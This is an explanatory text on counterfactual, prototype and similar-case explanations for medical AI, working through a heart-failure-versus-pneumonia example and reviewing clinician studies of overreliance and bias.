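### Finding the smallest change

A counterfactual is the smallest change to a patient's data that changes the prediction. Software finds it by solving this problem:

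minimise d(x, z) over all records z for which b(z) ≠ b(x)

Here x is the patient's real record, z is an altered version of it, b gives the model's diagnosis for a record, and d measures how different two records are. The software searches altered versions of the record for those that would change the model's diagnosis, then selects the one most like the real record.

With only two findings to change, anyone can do this by hand, using the same probabilities as for the woman's SHAP scores:

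| Change to her data | Probability of heart failure | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | Heart failure |
| No swelling | 0.65 | Heart failure |
| BNP at its reference value | 0.45 | Pneumonia |
| Both | 0.30 | Pneumonia |

Removing the swelling leaves the probability above the 0.5 threshold, so the prediction stays the same. Returning the BNP to its reference value flips the prediction. Changing both also flips it, but removing the swelling is unnecessary.

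The BNP doesn't even have to fall all the way. Suppose it is 900 picograms per millilitre today, the reference value is 100, and the model's probability rises in a straight line between the two. The share of the distance it has to fall is

(0.78 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.45) ≈ 0.85

That lowers the BNP to about 220, so the counterfactual rule is "if the BNP had been 220 or less, the model would have predicted pneumonia".

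Which change counts as smallest depends on how the developer measures distance, so one model can produce different explanations. On the same straight-line assumption, a patient without ankle swelling would cross the threshold at a BNP of about 560. The software can therefore lower the BNP by 680 and keep the swelling, or lower it by 340 and remove the swelling. If the developer adds up the changes in raw units and counts the swelling as one unit, the distance is 680 for changing the BNP alone and 341 for changing both, so the screen shows both changes. If the developer first divides BNP changes by the 800-point gap between the two values, the distances are 0.85 and 1.43, so the screen shows only the BNP change.

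A common solution is to put all inputs on a comparable scale. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of these methods, describes a distance that combines categories, such as swollen or not swollen, with numbers:

d(x, z) = (h / m) × share of categories that differ + ((m − h) / m) × scaled distance between the numbers

where h of the m inputs are categories. On this measure too, changing only the woman's BNP is the smaller change.

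### How LORE builds a rule

The distance comes from LORE (Local Rule-Based Explanations), a method that Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, designed for models whose inner workings are unavailable or unreadable. LORE needs only to be able to put as many records through the model as it likes. It works in four steps:

1. It generates artificial patients similar to the real one. A genetic algorithm alters and recombines records over ten generations and keeps the most suitable ones. It does this once for nearby patients who get the same diagnosis as the real patient, and once for nearby patients who get the other diagnosis.
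2. It labels each artificial patient with the model's diagnosis.
3. It fits a small decision tree that reproduces those labels.
4. It follows the real patient's path through the tree, which gives a rule for the prediction. It then collects the paths that end in the other diagnosis and keeps those with the fewest conditions that the real patient fails. These are the counterfactual rules.

The artificial sample needs to be balanced because if the software drew similar patients at random, nearly all of them might get the same diagnosis, and the tree would have little data for learning where the diagnosis changes.

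For the breathless woman, LORE might produce this tree:

| BNP | Ankles | Model's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 220 or less | Either | Pneumonia |
| Above 220 | Swollen | Heart failure |
| Above 220, up to 560 | Not swollen | Pneumonia |
| Above 560 | Not swollen | Heart failure |

Her own path gives the rule "BNP above 220 and swollen ankles, therefore heart failure". Two other paths lead to pneumonia. The first requires only a BNP of 220 or less, which is one condition she fails. The second is for patients without swelling, and she fails two of its conditions because her ankles are swollen and her BNP is above 560. LORE reports the first path's rule because she fails fewer conditions on it.

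The patient's rule lists swollen ankles, so a physician could reasonably assume that the prediction depended on them, but at her BNP level the model would have predicted heart failure without them. The conditions in such a rule are together enough for the prediction, but some of them may be unnecessary for this patient.

LORE's rules give a range of values, such as "220 or less", while the minimisation alone gives one altered patient with a single BNP value. This difference may affect how people respond. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found in an experiment that counterfactuals with a range increased participants' reliance on the AI compared with no explanation, but those with a single value had no significant effect. The increase disappeared when the researchers hid key features from the participants.

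### A BNP that is always high

Suppose the physician finds in the woman's old laboratory results that her BNP was between 850 and 950 when she felt well. The rule then becomes useful, because it shows that while her ankles are swollen, the model will predict pneumonia only if her BNP is 220 or less, which it never is. The physician can also enter her data without the swelling and see that the model still gives heart failure a probability of 0.65.

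This model would have diagnosed heart failure in her whatever was wrong with her lungs, so its prediction gives the physician almost no information about whether she has pneumonia today. The attribution chart supports the same conclusion, but the physician would have to work out from the length of a bar that the diagnosis depends on the feature it represents.

None of these rules mention the fever. The cruder version of the model ignores her temperature, so the tree never splits on it. Rules for a better model, one that counts fever as evidence against heart failure, might omit it too. Removing her fever would make heart failure more probable, so a counterfactual could include temperature only by raising it further. A physician who reads "if the BNP had been 220 or less, pneumonia" is reminded of the right diagnosis but isn't shown the fever, which is the best evidence for it.

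### Considering the opposite

People can counter confirmation bias by considering the opposite, or deliberately asking what would be true if their current belief were wrong. The woman's physician might ask, "If this were pneumonia, what would I expect to find?" Supporters of counterfactual rules can argue that a rule starts this process for the physician, because it includes the rival diagnosis and she sees it when she might otherwise stop looking.

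Research on the psychology of imagination offers some support for this. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) describes an experiment in which people looked at pictures while they listened to a story. When they heard "if there had been roses in the shop then there would have been lilies", they looked at a picture of both flowers, then within a few hundred milliseconds at the same picture crossed out, and their eyes went back and forth between the two. When they heard "if there are roses then there are lilies", they looked only at the flowers. People seem to think of two possibilities when they hear a counterfactual sentence, but only one when they hear a factual sentence.

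Imagining an alternative can also weaken a firm judgement. In another set of experiments, people rated the moral acceptability of certain immoral acts, such as a passenger's demand that a Muslim passenger be moved to another seat, at about 5 to 10 out of 100. After spending twenty seconds completing the sentence "it would be morally acceptable if…", they rated the same acts at about 45 to 50. People who only had to label the act, for example as racism, did not change their ratings.

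That is a large effect, but these people had learned nothing new about the acts. They changed their judgments because they had invented circumstances that excused the acts. A physician who imagines the opposite diagnosis may likewise become less certain of a correct one. Imagining it helps when it leads her to look for evidence, such as the old BNP results, but is less clearly helpful when it only lowers her confidence.

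The participants also had to think of the alternative themselves, whereas LORE gives the physician a counterfactual rule. Considering the opposite would make her ask what pneumonia looks like, and fever would be among the first answers. LORE searches only the model's inputs for values that would have changed its output.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) discusses counter-explanations, which give reasons why the AI might be wrong and evidence for other answers. They are closer to considering the opposite than counterfactual rules are. Earlier studies cited in the paper found less overreliance with counter-explanations than with ordinary supporting explanations. Those studies tested counter-explanations, so their results are not evidence that counterfactual rules reduce overreliance.

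### Better understanding or more persuasion?

Byrne's review also covers experiments in which people saw an AI's decisions with explanations and then tried to predict its decisions in new cases. People predicted better with counterfactual explanations than with none, but causal explanations ("because…") helped just as much. People still tended to rate the counterfactuals as more helpful.

Counterfactuals did persuade people more often than causal explanations. Byrne and her colleagues used a problem about a disease that will kill 600 people. Programme A is certain to save 200, while Programme B has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose A. When an AI recommended the option they had rejected without explaining why, only a fifth to a quarter of them switched. When it added that in previous cases the outcome would have been worse with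 their choice, a third to nearly a half switched. The matching causal explanation, that the outcome in previous cases had been good because of the recommended option, had no such effect. About half switched when a human expert made the recommendation without an explanation.

Byrne suggests that people who choose A haven't thought through the fact that 400 people will die, and that a counterfactual helps them do so. If that is right, it is good evidence that counterfactuals can reduce the influence of a first judgement.

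But both programmes save 200 people on average, so nobody who switched made a better decision by that standard. The result shows that people moved towards the machine's choice, which would also happen if they anchored more strongly on an AI. Counterfactuals could lead a physician who correctly suspects pneumonia to change their mind in the same way. The counterfactuals in these experiments also described how a different choice would have changed the outcome for patients, whereas "If the BNP had been 220" describes only a change in the model's output.

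### What a rule can get wrong

A counterfactual about a model's output is easy to mistake for a claim about the patient's disease. People don't usually treat a counterfactual as a statement of cause, as Byrne shows with a story about a man who takes an unusual route home and is hit by a drunk driver. Participants say that the crash wouldn't have happened if he had taken his normal route, but they name the drunk driver as the cause. A physician using a medical model may have no such story to help her distinguish the counterfactual from the cause. She might take "if the BNP had been lower, pneumonia" to mean that a BNP of 900 rules pneumonia out.

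A rule can also contain conditions that make little medical sense. *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2023) describes Doctor XAI, which follows much the same steps as LORE but starts from real patients with similar histories. Its rule for one patient with a predicted heart attack had three conditions: a record of a procedure to widen a heart artery, a record of narrowed heart arteries, and no diagnosis of diabetic nerve damage at the last visit. The first two are sensible, but the third is baffling because diabetes makes heart attacks more likely. The third condition presumably helped the tree copy the model's answers for a small group of similar patients, and it would be a poor guide to who has heart attacks.

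The tree also doesn't copy the model perfectly. Panigutti and colleagues tested Doctor XAI on 1,000 heart patients, using a model that predicted all the diagnoses each patient would receive at the next visit. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement with the model, the best version scored 0.90 on average. A simpler version, trained only on similar real patients and without using medical knowledge to find them, scored 0.73. Some rules will therefore misdescribe how the model made its decision, and a physician can't tell which ones.

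Other counterfactuals are impossible to bring about. Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old without a job who is refused a loan of 10,000. Under one counterfactual rule, he would get a loan if he were over 25 and asked for 5,000 or less, but he can't change his age. Under the other, he would get the loan if he had a clerk's job and a car, and he can look for a job.

Suggesting an impossible change is a serious flaw in advice to an applicant. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses using counterfactuals to understand a decision, to contest it and to alter future decisions. Only the last use requires a change that the person can make. A physician has no need for that use, since lowering the BNP on the screen would do nothing for the patient. She wants to understand the prediction and perhaps to reject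 it, and an impossible change can help her do both. Because the woman's BNP is never 220, her physician can tell from the counterfactual that the model is unsuited to her.

Artificial patients are more of a problem when they are impossible in ways that nobody notices. One version of Doctor XAI varies each feature independently, which Panigutti and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Real findings come in groups. A method that ignores this can build its tree partly on patients who could not exist, for whom the model's outputs mean very little.

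The loan example also has two counterfactual rules, and many patients would have more, but a screen has room for only one or two. If the developer chooses a distance measure that ranks a rule about BNP above one about a finding the physician could check at the bedside, the physician won't know that the bedside rule existed.

Finally, the rule might strengthen the belief it was supposed to challenge. Byrne notes that people who hear a counterfactual quickly try to recover the facts. Here the fact is a BNP of 900, about four times the value at which the prediction would change. A physician who already favours heart failure could take that gap as strong evidence for the diagnosis, but it measures the distance from the model's threshold, which for this patient is unrelated to the strength of the evidence. No experiment described here has tested how often physicians read a rule this way.

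### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual for an X-ray is an altered version of that X-ray. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) describes the task as identifying the changes to an image that would lead the model to a different diagnosis. Software that generates realistic images then makes those changes, so a physician might see her patient's X-ray beside a version that the model would classify as healthy.

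The smallest pixel change that flips an image model's prediction is often too small to see, so it would be useless as an explanation. The changes have to be visible and look like anatomy. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) describes an animation that gradually turns the patient's image into the altered one, with a heatmap to help the viewer find what changed. Two radiologists used it to judge whether a model's predictions were correct.

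The largest comparison of counterfactual images with heatmaps used GANterfactual, a method that Mertes and colleagues published in 2022 for people without medical training. According to a review by Ud Din and colleagues, the researchers randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images or explanations from one of two attribution methods, LIME or LRP. Those who saw the counterfactuals reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction, with large differences between the groups.

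The study was well designed, with random assignment, validated questionnaires and a sample size chosen in advance, but its participants were not clinicians. People who can't read X-rays gain a lot from seeing a sick lung next to a healthy-looking one, because they can't interpret a coloured patch without knowing what should be there. Radiologists already know what a healthy lung looks like, so they may gain less from the comparison.

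*Show Me How* (2025) gives another reason for caution with laypeople. In its study, a chatbot helped non-experts use counterfactual explanations. Novices seemed inclined to rely on the chatbot too much, while users who knew more about AI were warier of its answers. This is the researchers' impression from watching the users, and they did not measure overreliance.

In a 2023 study of overreliance among therapists and laypeople, Lee and Chew compared counterfactuals with salient features, a form of feature attribution. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites their work in warning that excessive deference to AI advice can cause severe harm in clinical decision support. The therapists' results need to be read separately, because an average over both groups could mostly reflect the laypeople.

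### Epilepsy specialists rate three kinds of argument

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, put counterfactuals in front of eight physicians from two German epilepsy departments. The physicians read ten reports about real patients who had briefly lost consciousness. Each patient had had an epileptic seizure, a faint, or a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has a psychological cause. The physicians gave their own diagnosis and reasons, and then rated three arguments for the diagnosis, each written from a template:

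- Attribution: because two features are present, the patient most likely has this diagnosis.
- Counterfactual: if two features had been different, the patient would most likely have the second diagnosis, and if two others had been different, the third.
- Exclusion: because of two features, the second diagnosis is unlikely, and because of two others, so is the third.

The physicians rated the attribution arguments as the easiest to understand, the most plausible and the most complete. The completeness rating surprised the researchers, because only the other two kinds of argument mentioned the alternative diagnoses.

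Some of that advantage may come from the templates, which gave a counterfactual argument two sentences and up to four features, but an attribution argument only one sentence and two features. The researchers also edited the attributions when one of the model's two most important features was not among those medical experts had judged relevant to the diagnosis. They replaced it with a less important feature that the experts had judged relevant, which makes the argument more plausible to a physician but less faithful to the model. They describe no such correction for the counterfactuals.

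Although the physicians recorded a diagnosis first, the study can't show whether any of the arguments reduced confirmation bias, because nobody chose a wrong diagnosis for any patient (two answers were missing). The physicians were also confident, with an average certainty of 4.1 out of 5. An argument that made them reconsider would have had no mistaken belief to correct, and might only have annoyed them.

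When the physicians wrote their own explanations of a case for someone else, they most often justified the diagnosis by calling the case typical of it. They also ruled out alternatives or listed symptoms, and they often combined these approaches. The researchers found no counterfactuals among these patterns, so the physicians did consider the opposite diagnosis, but by ruling it out. Even so, they gave low ratings to the machine's arguments that ruled out alternatives, and most said they wouldn't use any of the three kinds of argument to explain a case to a colleague. In interviews, they said they had not been told how reliable the arguments or the predictions were.

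### Advice that moves and rules that reassure

In their 2023 paper, Panigutti and colleagues tested the display with blue and yellow dots, which is part attribution and part counterfactual, on 41 health workers, 11 of them doctors. The median weight of advice was 0.33 with the explanation and 0.12 without it.

This study's sample overlaps with that of their smaller study, as the same participant's complaint about a "lengthy and arduous process" appears in both papers, so it is not an independent replication. The AI was again right about every patient, so the larger sample only strengthens the evidence that the whole display moved people towards correct advice.

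Four physicians who looked closely at a rule-based display rejected it. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a screen for a system that will recommend ventilator settings in intensive care. Future users first saw sketches of 17 kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals. They chose five, which included rules but not counterfactuals. In the next round, the four physicians saw a mock-up that showed the rules as either an "if-then" sentence or a decision tree.

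The clinicians all asked the researchers to remove the counterfactual rules. One wrote "False security". Two others likewise feared that the rules would make the model look much simpler than it was, and that inexperienced staff would learn relationships from them that nobody had clinically validated. Adding a warning that the rules were only an approximation would have taken up further resources.

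These correspond to the rule LORE produces for the prediction itself, not to its counterfactual rules. But the physicians' objections apply to both kinds of rule, since both come from the same simplified tree. A nurse who repeatedly saw "if the BNP had been 220 or less, pneumonia" might well come to treat 220 as a medical threshold.

The evidence is weak. The four were residents from one hospital who had worked on the project from early on, and they judged the rules in a group discussion while looking at a mock-up with invented data. The study did not observe anyone making a mistake by relying on a rule. The residents' ratings do fit their worry, however. Three agreed that the rules were appealing and easy to understand, and all four judged them unsuitable for clinical work. The researchers then dropped the rules from the session with the intensive-care nurses, so only the residents assessed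 them.

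## Prototypes and similar cases

A similar case is a real earlier patient, usually with a known diagnosis, whereas a counterfactual rule describes a hypothetical version of the current patient. Physicians already reason from similar cases when a patient reminds them of someone they have treated.

Some models calculate the prediction by comparing the patient with stored prototypes, so the prototypes on the screen helped produce it. Others make the prediction another way and then search an archive for patients who look similar. The physician sees a picture and a diagnosis either way, but a case from an archive search may not have contributed to the prediction.

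### ProtoPNet, step by step

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built the best-known model that predicts from prototypes, ProtoPNet (prototypical part network). They trained it on photographs of 200 bird species, with ten prototypes per species. It classifies a new photograph in four steps:

1. A neural network divides the image into a grid, 7 by 7 in the bird study, and describes each cell with a list of numbers.
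2. The model measures the distance between every cell and every prototype. A prototype is also a list of numbers, and it describes one part of a training image, such as a woodpecker's head.
3. It turns the distances into similarity scores and keeps the highest score for each prototype, which indicates how strongly that part appears somewhere in the image.
4. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. The totals then become probabilities.

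The conversion in step 3 is

similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

where d is the distance and ε is a tiny number that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.02 gives a score of 3.9, and one of 0.5 gives 1.1. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.5 against a prototype head of that species and its wing scored 4.4 against a prototype wing.

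During training, the software first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, so that each image has a part close to a prototype of its own class and no part close to a prototype of another class. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest part of a real training image from the same class, so the screen can show an actual picture. Finally, it adjusts the weights in the sum, pushing those that link a prototype to other classes towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted the model to rely less on reasoning by exclusion.

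Suppose a ProtoPNet has learned to tell heart failure from pneumonia on X-rays, and the breathless woman's X-ray gets these scores:

| Prototype | Diagnosis of the training patient | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Heart failure | 3.2 |
| White area at the base of the lung | Heart failure | 2.3 |
| White area at the base of the lung | Pneumonia | 2.9 |
| Blurred edge of the heart | Pneumonia | 1.3 |

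If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own diagnosis and 0 for the other, heart failure gets 5.5 and pneumonia 4.2. The probability of heart failure is then

e^5.5 / (e^5.5 + e^4.2) ≈ 0.79

This prediction is wrong too, but a physician who sees all four rows of the table could notice signs of the error. The white area in the patient's lung looks more like the pneumonia patient's than the heart failure patient's, and her enlarged heart, which may have been there for years, decided the result. If the screen shows only the prototypes for the predicted diagnosis, the physician sees a large heart and what looks like fluid.

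### What a match does not reveal

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of research on prototype-based models, gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: the model's last step is a simple weighted sum, the sum uses only similarities to prototypes, and the prototypes are meaningful, representative parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but it can't guarantee that the prototypes mean anything to a physician.

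The model also measures similarity between lists of numbers, which may not be the similarity a person sees. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) misled ProtoPNet's comparisons with specially made noise and with the faint marks that JPEG compression leaves in an image. A physician might see white patches in two lung images and assume that the model matched the patches, when it had matched something about how the hospitals saved their files.

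Even a sound match doesn't show whether the model responded to the patch's brightness, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposes a method that explains the prototypes themselves. These explanations could help a careful reader, but they add more information to a screen that a physician may look at for only a few seconds.

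### Nearest neighbours and the choice of cases

A system that retrieves cases needs a measure of distance between patients. It calculates the distance from the new patient to every stored one and shows the closest few, called the nearest neighbours. These neighbours are the basis of the prediction if the system derives it from their diagnoses, but only illustrate it if a separate model makes the prediction.

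Here are four stored patients to compare with the breathless woman, who has a BNP of 900, swollen ankles and a fever. Each patient's distance from her is the difference in BNP divided by 800, as in the counterfactual example, plus 1 for each other finding that differs.

| Patient | BNP | Ankles | Fever | Diagnosis | Distance ignoring fever | Distance counting fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
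| A | 940 | Swollen | No | Heart failure | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| B | 820 | Swollen | No | Heart failure | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| C | 1,020 | Swollen | No | Heart failure | 0.15 | 1.15 |
| D | 300 | Swollen | Yes | Pneumonia | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the distance ignores fever, the three nearest patients all had heart failure, but if it counts fever, the pneumonia patient is the nearest. The same woman is matched to different patients depending on how the developer decides to define similarity.

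A developer may also restrict the search to patients with the predicted diagnosis, as Xu and colleagues did with the similar images in their dermatology experiment. The screen then shows A, B and C under either distance, and can never show a patient with a different diagnosis. A physician with confirmation bias would search selectively for supporting cases, and here the software has already done that for her. She sees three patients with a high BNP and swollen ankles who turned out to have heart failure, and she might not ask whether any of them had a fever.

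Showing the nearest patient with each diagnosis would put A beside D. Patient A had a BNP matching this woman's but no fever, while D had a fever but a much lower BNP. With the difference in fever visible, the physician would have to decide whether fever or BNP matters more in this case, and so would have a reason to open the old laboratory results.

The contrast works best when the rival case is similar to the patient's. *FunnyNodules* (2025), which presents an artificial dataset for testing explanations, describes "contrastive prototypes", which are chosen to be as far as possible from the patient in the model's internal measurements. They can show which features would lead the model to another diagnosis. But a pneumonia patient with a normal BNP, no ankle swelling and a fever would differ from this woman mainly in the findings that favour heart failure, so a physician could easily conclude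 that she doesn't look like a pneumonia patient.

A balanced pair has its own drawback, because showing one case of each disease makes the diagnoses look equally likely. If 45 of the 50 most similar patients had heart failure, the physician should know that. Those diagnoses came from physicians and tests, not the model, so the count is real evidence as long as the similarity measure reflects the findings that matter. I know of no reason a screen couldn't show both the pair, to help her see what to check, and the count, to show how often similar patients had each disease.

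### Brain waves and lung nodules

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) adapts ProtoPNet to recordings of electrical activity in the brains of intensive-care patients. Its prototypes are whole recordings instead of parts. Some prototypes lie between two classes, such as a seizure and a pattern that resembles one, so the model can represent borderline cases. The two-way heart failure model has no comparable way to represent a patient with both diseases.

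Eight medical professionals who were not experts in reading these recordings classified 100 of them with the AI and without it, two weeks apart and in random order. The AI showed them its prediction beside a comparable prototype. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 71% with the AI, but nobody saw the prediction without a prototype, so the prediction alone may have produced the whole gain. The researchers also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, leaving out the doubtful cases where a prototype might help or mislead most.

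A smaller study, *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024), did separate the two. In it, six radiologists judged whether 36 lung nodules, small round spots on a CT scan, were cancerous. The AI, Proto-Caps, rates visual features that radiologists use, such as how round a nodule is or whether it has spikes. It finds the closest prototype for each feature and predicts cancer from those prototypes. The radiologists saw only the prediction for 12 nodules, the prediction and feature ratings for another 12, and the prediction, ratings and prototype images for the remaining 12.

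When the AI was right, the radiologists were most accurate with the full explanation. When it was wrong, the full explanation made them less accurate than the prediction alone did, while the ratings without the images made little difference. The radiologists also tended to be more confident in wrong predictions as the explanation grew. *Interpretable Medical Image Classification using Prototype Learning and Privileged Information* (2023), which introduced Proto-Caps, had suggested that the prototypes could help to detect wrong classifications, but in this study they seem to have made them harder to detect.

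The result is fragile. The AI was wrong about half of the nodules, so there were only 36 readings of wrong predictions for each type of display, all from the same six people. Each display also came with different nodules, so the drop could have come from one set being harder. The radiologists saw a single slice instead of scrolling through the whole scan as they normally do, which Gallée and colleagues acknowledge may have made them easier to influence.

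Gallée and colleagues also cite an experiment with tables and texts in which prototypes gave people better signals that a prediction was unreliable than feature-based explanations did. A bad match may be easier to recognise in tables and texts than in medical images. It is easy to see whether two patients' ages differ, but judging whether two nodules have similar edges takes skill, and a radiologist who is told that they match may then see a resemblance.

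### Ten clinicians estimate the age of a fetus

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, tested prototypes with nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar (a doctor in specialist training). The participants used 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head to estimate how far pregnancies had progressed. Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the result on a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which they aren't trained to do.

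The participants first worked without the AI. At least a day later they saw the AI's estimate, given as a range of about two weeks, and at least a day after that they saw the estimate with its explanation. The explanation marked regions of the image and showed training images with similar regions. The AI was a ProtoPNet with 65 prototypes, far too many to display. In an ordinary version, four prototypes would have accounted for only 42% of the model's reasoning on average. The researchers raised that share to 80% by removing the weaker weights.

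The clinicians' mean error fell from 23.5 days without AI to 15.7 with the prediction and 14.3 with the explanation. Only the first drop was statistically significant. The AI alone was off by 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its predictions.

Results varied widely between clinicians. Six improved with the explanation, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. The 95% confidence interval for the average change, based on these ten results, is from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. Everyone saw the explanation last, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

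One clinician, whose error fell by 7.1 days, said that seeing which parts of the image the model used improved their understanding and trust. Their agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98%. Another lost interest in the AI because of the explanations and stopped revealing its predictions. This clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. A third found the marked regions confusing because they often had no visible relation to the test image. None of the factors the researchers asked about beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit.

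### Measuring appropriate reliance

The clinicians' weight of advice averaged 0.65 with the prediction and 0.71 with the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither value suggests excessive anchoring on the AI. Both are below the best weight of about 0.76 that the reported errors would imply if the clinicians' and the AI's errors were unbiased and independent.

Nicolson and colleagues also proposed a measure of appropriate reliance, meant for estimates such as ages where there is no natural line between right and wrong advice. It asks two yes-or-no questions about each image:

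- Did the clinician's estimate move closer to the AI's?
- Was the AI's estimate closer to the truth than the clinician's first one?

Clinicians over-relied on the model when they moved closer to a worse estimate and under-relied when they failed to move closer to a better one. Otherwise, their reliance was appropriate. They relied appropriately for 65.8% of images with the prediction and 69.2% with the explanation, again not a significant difference. With the explanation, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

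This measure improves on counting agreement because it takes the clinician's own accuracy into account, but it can misclassify both good and bad revisions. Suppose the true age is 30 weeks. If the clinician first says 29, the AI says 32 and the clinician moves to 30, the final estimate is correct, but the change counts as over-reliance because the AI was further from the truth than the clinician. If the clinician first says 28, the AI says 31 and the clinician moves to 33, the final estimate is worse than the first, but the change counts as appropriate because it is closer to the AI's estimate.

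The researchers say that the measure shows whether relying on the AI was justified, not whether the estimate improved. That is a reasonable choice for studying behaviour, but readers could easily mistake "appropriate reliance, 69%" for a success rate.

### Boxes or prototypes for chest X-rays

Prinster and colleagues published a much larger experiment in *Radiology* in 2024. They randomly assigned 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to one of two kinds of explanation for advice on chest X-rays. One group saw boxes around the regions that supposedly informed the advice. The other saw the patient's X-ray beside a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two similar.

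The AI was fictitious, and three radiologists had made the boxes and picked the examples. Each physician assessed eight patients and received wrong advice about two of them, chosen at random.

| Advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Mean time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Boxes | 92.8% | 19.0 seconds |
| Right | Prototype | 85.3% | 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong | Boxes | 23.6% | 19.6 seconds |
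| Wrong | Prototype | 26.1% | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes led to clearly better diagnoses than prototypes when the AI's advice was right. Prototypes had a small advantage when the advice was wrong, but this could be due to chance, and Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few cases to detect a real advantage. Even if both differences are exactly as measured, prototypes would give better results overall only if the AI were wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

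The individual cases suggest why boxes helped. When the AI correctly identified a broken rib, 64% of physicians who saw a box got the diagnosis right, compared with 46% of those who saw a prototype. The box showed them where to look for the fracture, which a picture of another patient's broken rib can't do. As with the annotations on brain scans, the benefit may come from locating the abnormality rather than from explaining the model.

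The researchers also measured what they call "simple trust", or how quickly physicians' diagnoses aligned with the advice or departed from it. Physicians aligned with the advice faster when it came with boxes than with prototypes, whether the advice was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues interpret this as physicians relying on the advice without verifying it, and warn that boxes might increase overreliance.

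The simple trust measure can't establish that reading. It divides agreement by time, and physicians spent about a fifth longer on advice with a prototype. If both groups agreed with the AI equally often, the time difference alone would give the boxes a score roughly a fifth higher. Physicians presumably spent some of the extra time comparing two X-rays, and a box may also make checking quicker. Showing that physicians skipped the check would require observing whether they returned to the X-ray and what they looked at.

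Physicians' confidence in their diagnoses and their ratings of the AI's usefulness did not differ significantly between the groups, so a survey of opinions alone would have missed a 7.5-point difference in accuracy. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the boxes helped, the prototypes did harm, or both.

### Checking the prediction against labelled images

*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) describes an interface that shows physicians example X-rays, with no claim that these explain the model. When the AI predicts, say, fluid around the lung, the screen shows four X-rays that physicians have already labelled with that diagnosis. The system selects them by label, not by their resemblance to the patient's X-ray. The physician then decides whether the patient's X-ray belongs with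 them. The method is called 2-factor retrieval because a correct diagnosis requires both that the AI retrieve the right images and that the physician recognise the match.

This avoids the problem of hidden similarity, because the images serve as reference examples, like those in a textbook, and aren't meant to show how the model reached its answer. But all four images show the predicted diagnosis, so a physician who notices that the patient doesn't fit has no image of the alternative to compare.

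Solomon and colleagues tested it online with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 X-rays, choosing from a list of 14 options, and saw three X-rays with each of the four displays below. The AI was right about two thirds of the X-rays.

| Display | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Prediction only | 64% | 27% |
| Prediction and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
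| Prediction and labelled images | 69% | 27% |

The researchers report that labelled images gave the highest overall accuracy, 70%, but that figure covers only cases where the AI was right. Across all cases, accuracy averaged about 55% with labelled images and 52% with the prediction alone. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and the effect of the AI being right or wrong did not vary significantly between displays.

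They also report that physicians with low confidence did about twice as well with labelled images as with the prediction alone, roughly 30% against 15%. Unsure physicians have the most to gain from a reminder of what the disease looks like. But each physician saw only three X-rays with each display, and only some of those answers were low-confidence.

When the AI was wrong, physicians were about as accurate with its advice as without it. Solomon and colleagues infer that physicians fell back on their own expertise, but elsewhere they describe physicians as overly trusting of the AI. These can't both be the main explanation, and the data don't show which one is. Physicians mostly got these X-rays wrong even without help, so, as in the dermatology experiment, wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much.

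### Whether any of this measures bias

The ultrasound study comes closest to measuring anchoring, because clinicians recorded an estimate before they saw the AI's and the researchers could measure how much each clinician then changed it. The study provides little evidence about confirmation bias. Its weight-of-advice measure excluded every image where the clinician's first estimate was already within a week of the AI's, and those are the cases in which a shared error would go unnoticed.

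The nodule, chest X-ray and labelled-image experiments measured accuracy, along with confidence or speed, but did not record what physicians thought before they saw the advice. Their results on wrong advice are relevant to overreliance, but they can't show whether anchoring or confirmation bias caused it. Physicians in the chest X-ray experiment studied each X-ray before they opened the advice, so having them type in a diagnosis at that point could have settled this with little extra effort.

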